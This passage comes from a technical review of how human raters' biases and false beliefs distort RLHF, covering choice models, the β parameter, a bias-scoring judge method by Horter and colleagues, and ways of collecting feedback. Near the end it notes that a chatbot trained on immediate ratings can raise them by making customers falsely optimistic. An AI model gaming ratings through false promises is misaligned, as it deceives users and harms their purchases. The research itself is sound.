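- **Interventions.** They placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan again from there.

The researchers scored each response by how closely the resulting route matched the best route for slippery ground rather than stable ground. The table gives the effects of the slippery-ground message compared with the stable-ground message, in standard deviations.

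| Effect | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Message on perceived risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Each extra unit of perceived risk on cautious feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Message on feedback through perceived risk (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Message on feedback by other routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two. On the grassy maps, perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the message's total effect, and on the icy maps it accounts for about a third. The rest may come from beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or from participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this second possibility by describing the ground without telling participants which route to choose.

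The researchers found no significant difference between the three types of feedback, so a developer can't expect to avoid the effects of a false belief by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. But the trial may have been too small to detect modest differences. It also randomised the message but not the perceived risk, so some people may have reported more risk and chosen safer routes simply because they were cautious. The researchers controlled for earlier answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The messages were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings.

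Raters can also be wrong about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater who compares a short drive along a cliff edge with a longer drive away from it. The short drive is better if the trained car will steer perfectly. A rater who wrongly expects that may prefer the short drive, and a car trained on that preference may go over the cliff.

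One version of the choice model assumes that people judge each action by how well things would go if the system then behaved as they expect. If a rater's expectations make their estimate of one action's value wrong by δ, the trained system's total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on future rewards. With γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times δ. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and compare single steps, and that the system learns each situation separately.

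Raters with accurate expectations usually produced higher rewards in the simulations, but not always. When the system moved at random half the time, raters who expected this produced an average reward of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who expected perfect control. When it moved at random only 10% of the time, raters who expected perfect control produced a higher average reward (3.11) than raters who expected the random moves (1.47).

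Dandekar and colleagues also showed people a video of a simulated car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to compare pairs of other drives. People who had seen the crash preferred the more cautious drives more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The crash may have reminded people that driving is dangerous, as well as changing their view of this car.

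### When a bias makes choices more informative

It seems natural that a perfectly rational person would be the easiest to learn from. Earlier work with simulated people found that this is often wrong, provided the developer knows the error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the standard equation for planning:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a situation, V(s), is the expected reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the next situation. Changing each part of this definition models a different human error. A smaller discount factor, γ, makes the person short-sighted, and distorted probabilities make them optimistic or pessimistic. Replacing the best action with a random choice weighted by value gives the standard choice model.

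In one simulation, a driver had to merge between other cars, and the developer wanted to know how much the driver cared about speed. There were four possible answers. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so watching them revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching this driver gave about one bit of information, half of what the developer needed to identify the answer.

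In the standard choice model, a rater's mistakes help show how much better one answer is than another. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the better answer, whether the difference is small or large. A noisy rater makes fewer mistakes as the difference grows, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates its size. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems, noisy behaviour identifies the reward completely while rational behaviour reveals nothing about it. They also found that every type of error they simulated, except a distorted response to gains and losses, could at some strength be more informative than rational behaviour.

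Their results were much worse when they treated a systematic error as noise. In some cases the inferred reward was less accurate than the developer's initial guess, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. If a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, the standard model infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them. Assuming the right kind of error but the wrong strength often still beat assuming noise, so developers with only a rough idea of the bias may still benefit from modelling it.

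### Learning the error from data

A developer could try to learn how the person plans instead of choosing an error in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a model that treats human error only as random noise can't distinguish this mistake from wanting to finish late.

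Researchers trained neural networks to imitate simulated people moving around a grid, then inferred the rewards from the networks. To get past the impossibility theorems, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and either that the developer knows the true reward on some tasks or that the person plans fairly well. They measured success by how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward.

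Across 12 kinds of simulated people, the learned models earned about 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when none were. The same kind of network earned 80% under the assumption that people are noisily rational and 67% under the assumption that they are perfectly rational. When no rewards were known, the method needed to start from the assumption that people plan fairly well, and it earned about 3% without it.

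But the networks were poor planners. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned models. Shah and colleagues concluded that the networks' poor planning lost more than learning the person's errors gained. This holds for the people in their tests who had a bias but no random error, where the exact algorithm usually did better despite its slightly wrong assumptions, but not for all those who made random errors. For one of them, the exact algorithm earned only 8.7%, while the learned model earned 91.4% when it was given some known rewards. The loss also came from the networks available in 2019, so it isn't a permanent limit on the approach.

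### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much error a small inaccuracy in the model can cause in the inferred reward. They measured the inaccuracy with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ.

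When actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, a developer's model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour and still, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour is chosen to differ from the model only at the exact actions in the recorded data. If the driver once turned the wheel by 12.7 degrees, this hypothetical person has a special liking for 12.7 degrees but not for 12.6 or 12.8. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the developer's dataset so precisely.

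Under stronger assumptions, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring limit. If θ* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward and θ̃ is the developer's estimate, then:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward, and c measures how sharply the probabilities of people's choices respond to the reward. Halving the inaccuracy of the model halves the limit on this error. The main assumption, *log-concavity*, roughly means that once a change in a reward makes an action less attractive, further change doesn't make it attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

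They also assume that, with perfect knowledge of how the person errs, only one reward would fit best. This sets aside the possibility that different rewards fit the same choices. For false beliefs, they show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the believed probabilities. But this bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9 and 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so it can be very loose when people plan far ahead. Optimisation can also magnify any error that remains in the reward.

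In one test, ten volunteers played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers made their model of the volunteers more accurate, its estimate of where the volunteers were trying to land improved steadily. This supports the theory in an easy case, where the reward was a single number and the researchers already knew its value.

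### What fitting β can and can't fix

A simpler option is to keep the standard choice model and measure β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues gave people tasks with a known reward, found the β that best explained their feedback, and used it to infer unknown rewards. They estimated β separately for each type of feedback, since people may compare two routes more reliably than they demonstrate one.

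A fitted β worked better than the usual default of 1 for simulated people who were short-sighted or focused only on the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimism, and an exact model of the bias often did much better than a fitted β. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult, but made little difference to what it learned from easy comparisons. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which type of feedback to request.

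A bias often affects only some choices, so these results need not contradict the Linda problem, where no positive β could correct the majority's mistake. Suppose someone makes 100 choices. In 90, they pick the option that is 1 point better. In the other 10, a bias makes them pick an option that is 6 points worse. Compare the true reward with the hypothesis that the person is indifferent to everything. At β = 1, those 10 mistakes make indifference about 160 million times as likely as the true reward. At β = 0.15, the few large mistakes no longer outweigh the many correct choices, and the true reward is nearly three times as likely as indifference.

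This is also why Ghosal and colleagues advise developers to guess β too low rather than too high. If a person picks an option that is 1 point worse, the probability of that choice under the true reward is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5. The advice depends on limiting the possible rewards, as they did by choosing from 1,000 candidates. An ordinary reward model has no such limit, so it can offset a lower β by widening the gaps between scores, as in the Linda problem. Using separate values of β for different types of feedback still matters in such a model, because they determine how much weight each type gets.

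Even with a limited list, no positive β can decide between a reward and its exact opposite in a way that the choices don't already favour. If r is one reward and −r is its opposite, the standard choice model gives:

ln(P(choices | r) / P(choices | −r)) = β × (sum of the leads of the chosen options under r)

Changing β changes the size of this number but not its sign. In the example of 100 choices, the sum is 90 − 60 = 30, so the evidence favours the true reward over its opposite at any positive β. If 75 of 100 raters choose the wrong answer in the Linda problem and the right answer's reward is 1 point higher, the sum is 25 − 75 = −50, so the evidence favours the opposite reward.

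The developer could at least use calibration to detect misleading feedback. If the known tasks included many questions like the Linda problem, the best-fitting β for those questions would be −1.10, or zero if the developer ruled out negative values. Either value would be a reason not to take that feedback at face value. But a single β fitted to a mixture of easy and misleading questions could come out positive, and the developer could miss the problem. This is one reason Horter and colleagues set β separately for each judgement.

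## Giving less weight to judgements that look biased

Horter and colleagues set β for each judgement using a language model, which they call a judge. The model estimates how likely it is that a choice came from a cognitive bias. The higher the estimate, the less the choice counts in training.

### From a bias score to a trained assistant

The method has four steps:

1. The judge reads the question and the answer that the rater chose. It returns D, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
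2. A formula turns this score into a rationality parameter: β = logistic(k(θ − D)). The threshold, θ, is the score at which β is one half, and k determines how sharply β falls as D rises past the threshold.
3. The developers fit the reward model by minimising the sum of −ln(logistic(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all the judgements. This is the standard choice model, except that β varies from one judgement to the next.
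4. They freeze the reward model and train the assistant against it. Horter and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the assistant generates several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

A choice with a β close to zero fits almost any reward, so it has little effect on the scores.

### Why the score belongs to the chosen answer

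If a developer instead flagged questions that tend to mislead people and gave less weight to every judgement on them, the raters who avoided the mistake would lose as much weight as the raters who made it, so the majority would still win. A low β would also waste the unusually useful feedback from a rater who picks "bank teller" despite the description of Linda.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a set of 21 questions. When β depended only on the question, the trained assistant answered correctly 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). When β depended only on the chosen answer, the assistant was right 54.6% of the time. Combining the two scores gave 50.2%, so they dropped the question score. The test set is too small to show that the combination is worse than the answer score alone, but the choice model does predict that the question score would fail on its own.

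### When the correct answer wins

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one. Let x be the correct answer's lead in reward, β_c the weight of the correct label and β_b the weight of each biased label. The fitted reward maximises:

ln(logistic(β_c x)) + 3 ln(logistic(−β_b x))

This curve has a single peak. Its slope at x = 0 is (β_c − 3β_b)/2, so the peak is at a positive x only if β_c is more than three times β_b. In general, β_c/β_b has to be greater than the ratio of biased to correct labels.

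The table shows what happens if θ = 0.5 and the judge gives the correct choice a D of 0.2 and the biased choice a D of 0.8.

| Setting | β for the correct label | β for each biased label | Ratio | Correct answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
| k = 2 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 1.8 | −1.08 |
| k = 3.66 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| k = 10 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 20 | 2.6 |

The judge's scores are equally good in the last three rows, but with k = 2 the wrong answer still wins by almost as much as with no weighting. For these scores the ratio is e^(0.3k), so k has to be above 3.66 to overcome a three-to-one majority and above 5.4 to overcome a five-to-one majority.

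Horter and colleagues used much higher values. They tried many combinations of k and θ and kept the one that was most accurate on a validation set. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which gives a β of 0.95 to a choice with a D of 0.3 and a β of 0.05 to one with a D of 0.5. With these values the formula is close to a filter that keeps choices below the threshold and discards the rest. On the smaller dataset k was 100 and θ was the median bias score in the training data, which puts half of those scores above the threshold regardless of how many choices are actually biased.

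Down-weighting can't help if every rater makes the same mistake, because with no correct labels, even a very small β leaves the biased answer ahead. Xu, Ye and colleagues' version of DPO instead estimates the probability that each label is the reverse of what the person intended. A label that is probably reversed can count as evidence for the other answer. This could recover the correct answer from unanimous mistakes, but only by relying even more heavily on the estimate.

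### Two sets of questions with known answers

The smaller dataset, BRU, comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A psychologist developed its 205 multiple-choice questions with help from a medical data expert, and people annotated the correct answers by hand. The questions cover eight biases, including anchoring, the sunk-cost fallacy and the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake in the Linda problem.

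The larger dataset, CogBias, contains 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. It is based on *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), in which Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues wrote a template for each bias and had a language model fill in the details. They designed the tests to measure bias in language models, usually by comparing answers to two versions of a question. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. A higher answer to the second version indicates anchoring, but no particular percentage is correct. Horter and colleagues reduced the tests to a choice between two options and treated one as correct.

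That treatment is questionable for some of the tests. The loss-aversion test offers a choice between a certain gain of a and a gamble with an even chance of winning λa or losing a, where λ is greater than 2. It counts a consistent preference for the certain gain as bias, on the grounds that the gamble pays more on average. But the gamble pays (λ − 1)a/2 on average, which is more than a only if λ is greater than 3. Someone who chooses a certain $100 over an even chance of winning $250 or losing $100 is turning down a gamble worth $75 on average. Even when the gamble pays more on average, a cautious person may have good reason to refuse it.

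No human raters took part in the experiments. For each question, Horter and colleagues created one label that favoured the correct answer and, in the main experiment, three that favoured the biased one. Real raters would disagree more on some questions than on others and make mistakes that don't fit any named bias.

### What the weighting achieved

In the main experiment, Horter and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and tested it on 2,900 CogBias questions that they had kept out of training. It gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. Models trained on the same labels with a fixed or random β were right only about 1.8% of the time, because they had learned the majority's mistake. The researchers also varied the mix of labels:

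| Correct to biased labels | Fixed β = 1 | Separate β for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied randomly between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The model only had to answer A or B, so random guessing would be right half the time. The result for three biased labels is clearly better than that, but the result for five is only slightly better. The gap of almost 66 points between 1.8% and 67.6% mostly shows how much the fixed β lowered accuracy.

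A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The training did little or no harm elsewhere. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

The BRU results are much weaker. The trained model was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, while a fixed β gave 9–10%. The trained model scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained one, but with 21 test questions that difference could easily be chance.

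All the CogBias questions about one bias follow the same template, so a model could do well by learning which kind of answer is correct for each template. Training it on one dataset and testing it on the other is a better way to check whether it has learned anything general. Horter and colleagues gave the BRU-trained model 100 anchoring questions from CogBias. It got 44.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The difference was statistically significant, and they find it encouraging given how small BRU is, but both scores are below 50%.

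### Results for each type of bias

The judge for BRU was a version of ChatGPT. It gave the biased answer a higher D than the correct one in 98.0% of pairs. For CogBias, the researchers used a version of Mistral-7B and adjusted its scores using some annotated examples. This judge ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly, but its accuracy varied widely between biases. The trained model's improvement over the fixed-β model was more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but at most one point on the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The average of 67.6% therefore combines large successes on most biases with almost complete failures on a few.

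A rough calculation suggests why there is so little in between. Suppose the reward model learns a single tendency for each template, and the weighting either keeps or removes each label entirely. One correct label then survives for each question the judge gets right, and three biased labels survive for each question it gets wrong. If q is the share of questions it gets right, the correct labels outnumber the biased ones only if q > 3(1 − q), or q > 75%. With five biased labels per question, the judge has to be right more than 83% of the time, and with one, more than 50%. This fits the fall in accuracy as the share of biased labels grew, and the finding that the judge's accuracy was below 80% for every bias with almost no improvement. Real scores are messier, since a judge can put both answers on the same side of the threshold.

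Horter and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly insensitive to a judge's mistakes. They added random errors to the CogBias scores until the judge was right only 57% of the time. The average difference in β when the judge was right was still 1.12 times the average difference when it was wrong. But they didn't train new models on the recalculated weights. If each question had one correct label and three biased ones, and a filter removed every label the judge called biased, a judge that is right 57% of the time would leave 57 correct labels and 129 biased ones for every 100 questions.

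They also report that the weakest judges did no harm, but these judges had little opportunity to do any because the fixed-β model was already wrong almost every time. A poor judge could do a lot of damage where most raters are right, and they tested no fixed ratio with a majority of correct labels.

### Weights that don't need a judge

Earlier methods took their weights from what developers know about the raters or the task. Ghosal and colleagues fitted one β to each type of feedback. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on both the rater and the question, so that a cardiologist's view could count for more on a heart scan than on a rash. They tested this with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different part of the task. In a simulated walking task, the average final reward was 890 when the system always asked the most reliable teacher and 259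 when it chose teachers at random. But Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the system each teacher's true β, which they say would not be feasible with real people.

A less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask. In simulations with 21 raters, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) found that the best approach was to ask reliable raters first, to learn which option was better, and then noisier ones, to learn by how much.

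*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* is closer to the approach of Horter and colleagues. It adjusts the choice model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences, given gaps in their knowledge and judgement. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

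Other methods estimate reliability from the feedback itself. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, learn the rewards and each worker's reliability together, and report that their algorithm copes well with workers who answer carelessly or try to mislead it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, estimate the probability that each label is correct. If p is the model's current probability that the chosen answer is the better one, and η is the rater's estimated reliability, this probability is:

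w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The formula works well for random errors but makes a shared bias worse. Suppose the model has learned from the majority in the Linda problem to give "feminist bank teller" a 75% probability of being the better answer, and every rater has an estimated reliability of 80%. A label for "feminist bank teller" then gets a w of 92%, and a label for "bank teller" gets 57%. The raters who were right lose influence because they disagree with the majority. The formula does learn a collective consensus, as Cao and colleagues say they want. But a developer who thinks the consensus is wrong needs evidence from outside it, which Horter and colleagues rely on the judge to provide.

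There is also little evidence so far that reweighting helps with ordinary preference data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tried more than ten signs of reliability on six datasets, including raters' English proficiency and how consistent their choices were. On four datasets, weighting by the best of these signs had an effect equivalent to zero, and on two it made predictions worse. But these tests measured how well the models predicted people's recorded preferences, so they don't rule out that a method could help by correcting a shared bias.

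### Whether the judge replaces the rater

When the judge gives one answer a high D and the other a low one, its scores matter far more than the number of people who chose each, so the learned reward would be hard to describe as the raters' preference. Suppose many people rate the two drafts of advice for the person deciding whether to leave a steady job. The judge gives choosing "stay" a D of 0.5, because it looks like loss aversion, and choosing "leave" a D of 0.3. With the CogBias settings, more than 20 people would have to choose "stay" for each person who chose "leave" before the reward model scored "stay" higher.

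People's choices still decide the outcome when neither answer looks biased. If both answers get a D of 0.1, choices for either one get a β very close to 1, and the majority wins. A judge that intervened only on clear mistakes would leave most questions to the raters. The experiments couldn't test this, because every question had one answer that the researchers had marked as biased.

The results would also look much the same if the reward model had learned only from the judge. On CogBias, picking the answer with the lower D would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the trained model. On BRU it would be right 98% of the time, about twice as often as the trained model. The simulated labels couldn't have improved on the judge because they were split in the same way on every question. A fairer test would use real raters, include questions where they are right and the judge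 is wrong, and compare the weighted model with one trained on the judge's choices alone.

The method may still be useful for teaching a model what a judge can recognise. Spotting a bias in someone else's answer may be easier than avoiding it, and some of Zhong and colleagues' results support this. GPT-4 answered only 33.2% of the BRU questions correctly without help, but 79.0% when the prompt named the relevant bias and told it to check for that bias. Outside a test, however, nobody tells the model which bias to look for. A related model, GPT-4o, identified the specific bias unaided in 65% of the questions.

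A judge can also share the raters' biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models, which gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. In an experiment from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two language-model judges checked the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also read a false warning from a supposed expert, and it still marked the transfer as failed. A judge reading the breathless patient's chart could similarly defer to the two clinicians who wrote "asthma" and give the anchored physician's choice a low D. Malberg and colleagues did not use a language model to check their dataset because they considered such judges too inconsistent and biased.

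A more accurate judge would help with the patient, but much less with the choice between jobs, where there is no equivalent of a heart scan. *JudgeProfile* (2026) points out that perceiving an answer's qualities well doesn't settle whose standards a judge should apply. By the theorem about planners and rewards, we can't tell from the choice to stay whether it came from a bias, so a judge that gives it a high D is adding an assumption.

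### The researchers' defence

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true against people's explicit feedback could be paternalistic. They say they reinterpret feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that the effort a mental shortcut may save a person does not justify building it into an assistant whose advice users may accept with little questioning.

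The second point answers part of an objection from Zhong and colleagues, who argue that some biases are useful shortcuts and that developers shouldn't try to remove them all. Software that can reread a whole chart in seconds has less need than a busy doctor to rely on an earlier diagnosis.

The first point defends the method well for the Linda problem, but less well in general. The formula for β doesn't limit the method to well-studied situations. The version that included a score for the situation came closer to doing so, but Horter and colleagues dropped it because it seemed to perform worse. In their experiments, the limit came from the choice of questions. A developer who applied the same formula to ordinary requests for advice would first have to decide which requests resemble the Linda problem and which resemble the choice between two jobs.

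## Collecting feedback that contains less bias

Developers can also change how they collect feedback so that it contains fewer errors. In the asthma case, they could ask the physician for a diagnosis before revealing what earlier clinicians wrote. In Google DeepMind's research plan, Shah and colleagues suggest either avoiding situations in which raters are likely to be badly biased or modelling the bias and correcting for it.

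### Training people to fit the choice model

The standard choice model assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher reward, but people can compare the rewards of action sequences in more than one way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could get people to compare them the way a training algorithm assumes. In their game, a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is five moves away, and a rater compares two unfinished routes of three moves each.

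| Route | Points so far | Moves left to the goal | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects two coins, moving away from the goal | −1 | 8 | 41 |
| Heads straight for the goal | −3 | 2 | 45 |

Most RLHF algorithms assume that raters judge by *partial return*, the points collected so far, which favours the route with coins. Raters who judge by *regret*, how far each route falls short of the best possible play, prefer the direct route. If most raters judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns the wrong reward. The routes so far differ only in their coins, so it would learn from a majority for the direct route that coins lose points.

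Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the point values, then tried three ways to move their choices towards one rule or the other. Some participants saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate it and practised. For the rest, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether people's choices moved closer to the intended rule than a control group's did.

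| Intervention | People in each group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Closer | Closer |
| Training | 10 | Closer | Closer |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Closer | No clear change |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly closer | No significant change |

Showing the number isn't practical outside an experiment, because the developers would already have to know the reward. Training is practical but tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating, which may explain why the training didn't carry over. Rewording the question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected results, but the only significant shift was towards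 regret, which wasn't the rule they intended.

Training people to fit the algorithm doesn't necessarily remove their errors. When people were trained to choose by partial return, their choices followed that rule much more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good play less often than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns, even when people follow the rule well. Training people to choose by regret improved both their fit to that rule and the learned reward.

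The researchers want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They told participants what to value, so their experiments can't show whether this would work with people's own preferences. For example, a cautious person choosing between two jobs could learn to add up the expected benefits of each. Their choices would then be easier to model, but the data would no longer reflect their caution, whether or not it was a mistake.

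The distinction between asking about outcomes and asking about decisions may be the most useful part of this work for a decision aid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way. A developer learns more by asking both questions than by asking only one. Neither wording would correct the feedback of the anchored physician, who sincerely believes that "asthma" reflects better decision-making.

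### Treating feedback as a survey

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly survey research and falls short of that field's standards. Developers often don't define whose views they want to measure or show that their questions measure what they intend. They also tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer, so the reward model partly learns the developers' own instructions.

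Survey researchers have long known that small changes in a question can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual questions. This is a problem for decision aids because opinions are also harder to check against another source.

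Bias from the order of the options is easier to deal with. Suppose 60% of raters would choose answer A if order had no effect, and whichever answer comes first gains 15 percentage points. If A always comes first, 75% choose it, and if it always comes second, 45% do. Showing each order to half the raters brings the average back to 60%, because each answer gets the 15-point gain equally often. Dandekar and colleagues also avoided describing the options in their driving survey as "first" and "second" or "left" and "right".

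Averaging is harder to justify when the wording changes how people see the choice. Averaging the two versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment would put support for the certain option at 47%, but this gives equal weight to the question about lives saved and the question about deaths, and nothing in the data shows that equal weighting is right.

Developers can also ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated or very similar questions in two existing datasets. One rater had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four groups:

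- In 25 cases, the rater probably had no opinion and answered because the task required it. The researchers call these *non-attitudes* and would drop them or give them less weight.
- In 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference from whatever came to mind. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
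- In four, the rater seemed to have misread or misunderstood the task, so developers should improve the instructions or screen raters.
- In one, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These proportions cover only inconsistent cases, not the whole dataset, but they show why a single correction for "noise" isn't enough. Raters with no opinion need a way to say so, while inconsistent answers from raters who see two sides of a question give developers useful information.

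In the second dataset, which contains ratings of how harmful requests are, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. As with the stability test, this doesn't show that the more consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Their checks also can't detect when one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting".

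Even when developers know that a design affects the answers, they may not know which design is better. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters who first went through a step meant to draw on their lived experience rated harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 in a control group. The step may have made them more perceptive or just more easily alarmed. Using language models as raters doesn't avoid the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that changing the task also changed the labels from seven models, by different amounts and in different directions, and that effects on people didn't predict effects on models.

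### Judging after the consequences

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it. A shopper may be pleased when a chatbot says that a television has the resolution they need, then discover at home that it doesn't. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback after the rater has seen the consequences. Real consequences can be slow or harmful, so they simulate them:

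1. The chatbot advises a customer, played by a language model.
2. The simulated customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needs.
4. An evaluator, who can be a person or another model, compares two such episodes with the outcomes in view.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons, using ordinary RLHF or DPO.

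A chatbot can raise its immediate ratings by making customers too optimistic, but false promises stop helping when the feedback is based on simulated outcomes that don't depend on what it told them. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues measured the benefit to customers on a scale where −1 means buying an unsuitable product, 0 means buying nothing and 1 means buying the cheapest suitable one. Training on immediate feedback led to an average of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the average was 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model did.

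Liang and colleagues also used language models as the evaluators during training, but then tested the chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with simulated hindsight.

| Average result | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
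| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who asked only about immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. The test favoured hindsight, though, because the researchers told participants which feature they needed, and participants had to learn only one fact to know whether the product had it. People who bought nothing received no new information, so their second ratings couldn't show that a chatbot had wrongly put them off a good product.

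Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the idea with real events in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Their browser extension asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, it collected second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When people changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it, often because they had checked the answer elsewhere. With eight participants, the study is better evidence that the method is workable than of how often opinions change.

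Many decisions have consequences that last much longer than a shopping trip. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, later events can still change the difference in value between two pieces of advice by up to:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose someone judges a job by its yearly reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.9. All future years together can be worth at most 10. After ten years, the remaining rewards could still change the comparison by up to 3.1.

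With hindsight, evaluators can also confuse good advice with good luck. If a riskier job works out 70% of the time, 30% of evaluators will see sensible advice end badly. This averages out over many simulations if the simulator has the probabilities right, but if it wrongly predicts that most such jobs fail, more simulations will repeat the mistake. Similarly, a real heart scan would correct the anchored physician, but a simulator that had learned from anchored clinicians might wrongly confirm the asthma diagnosis.

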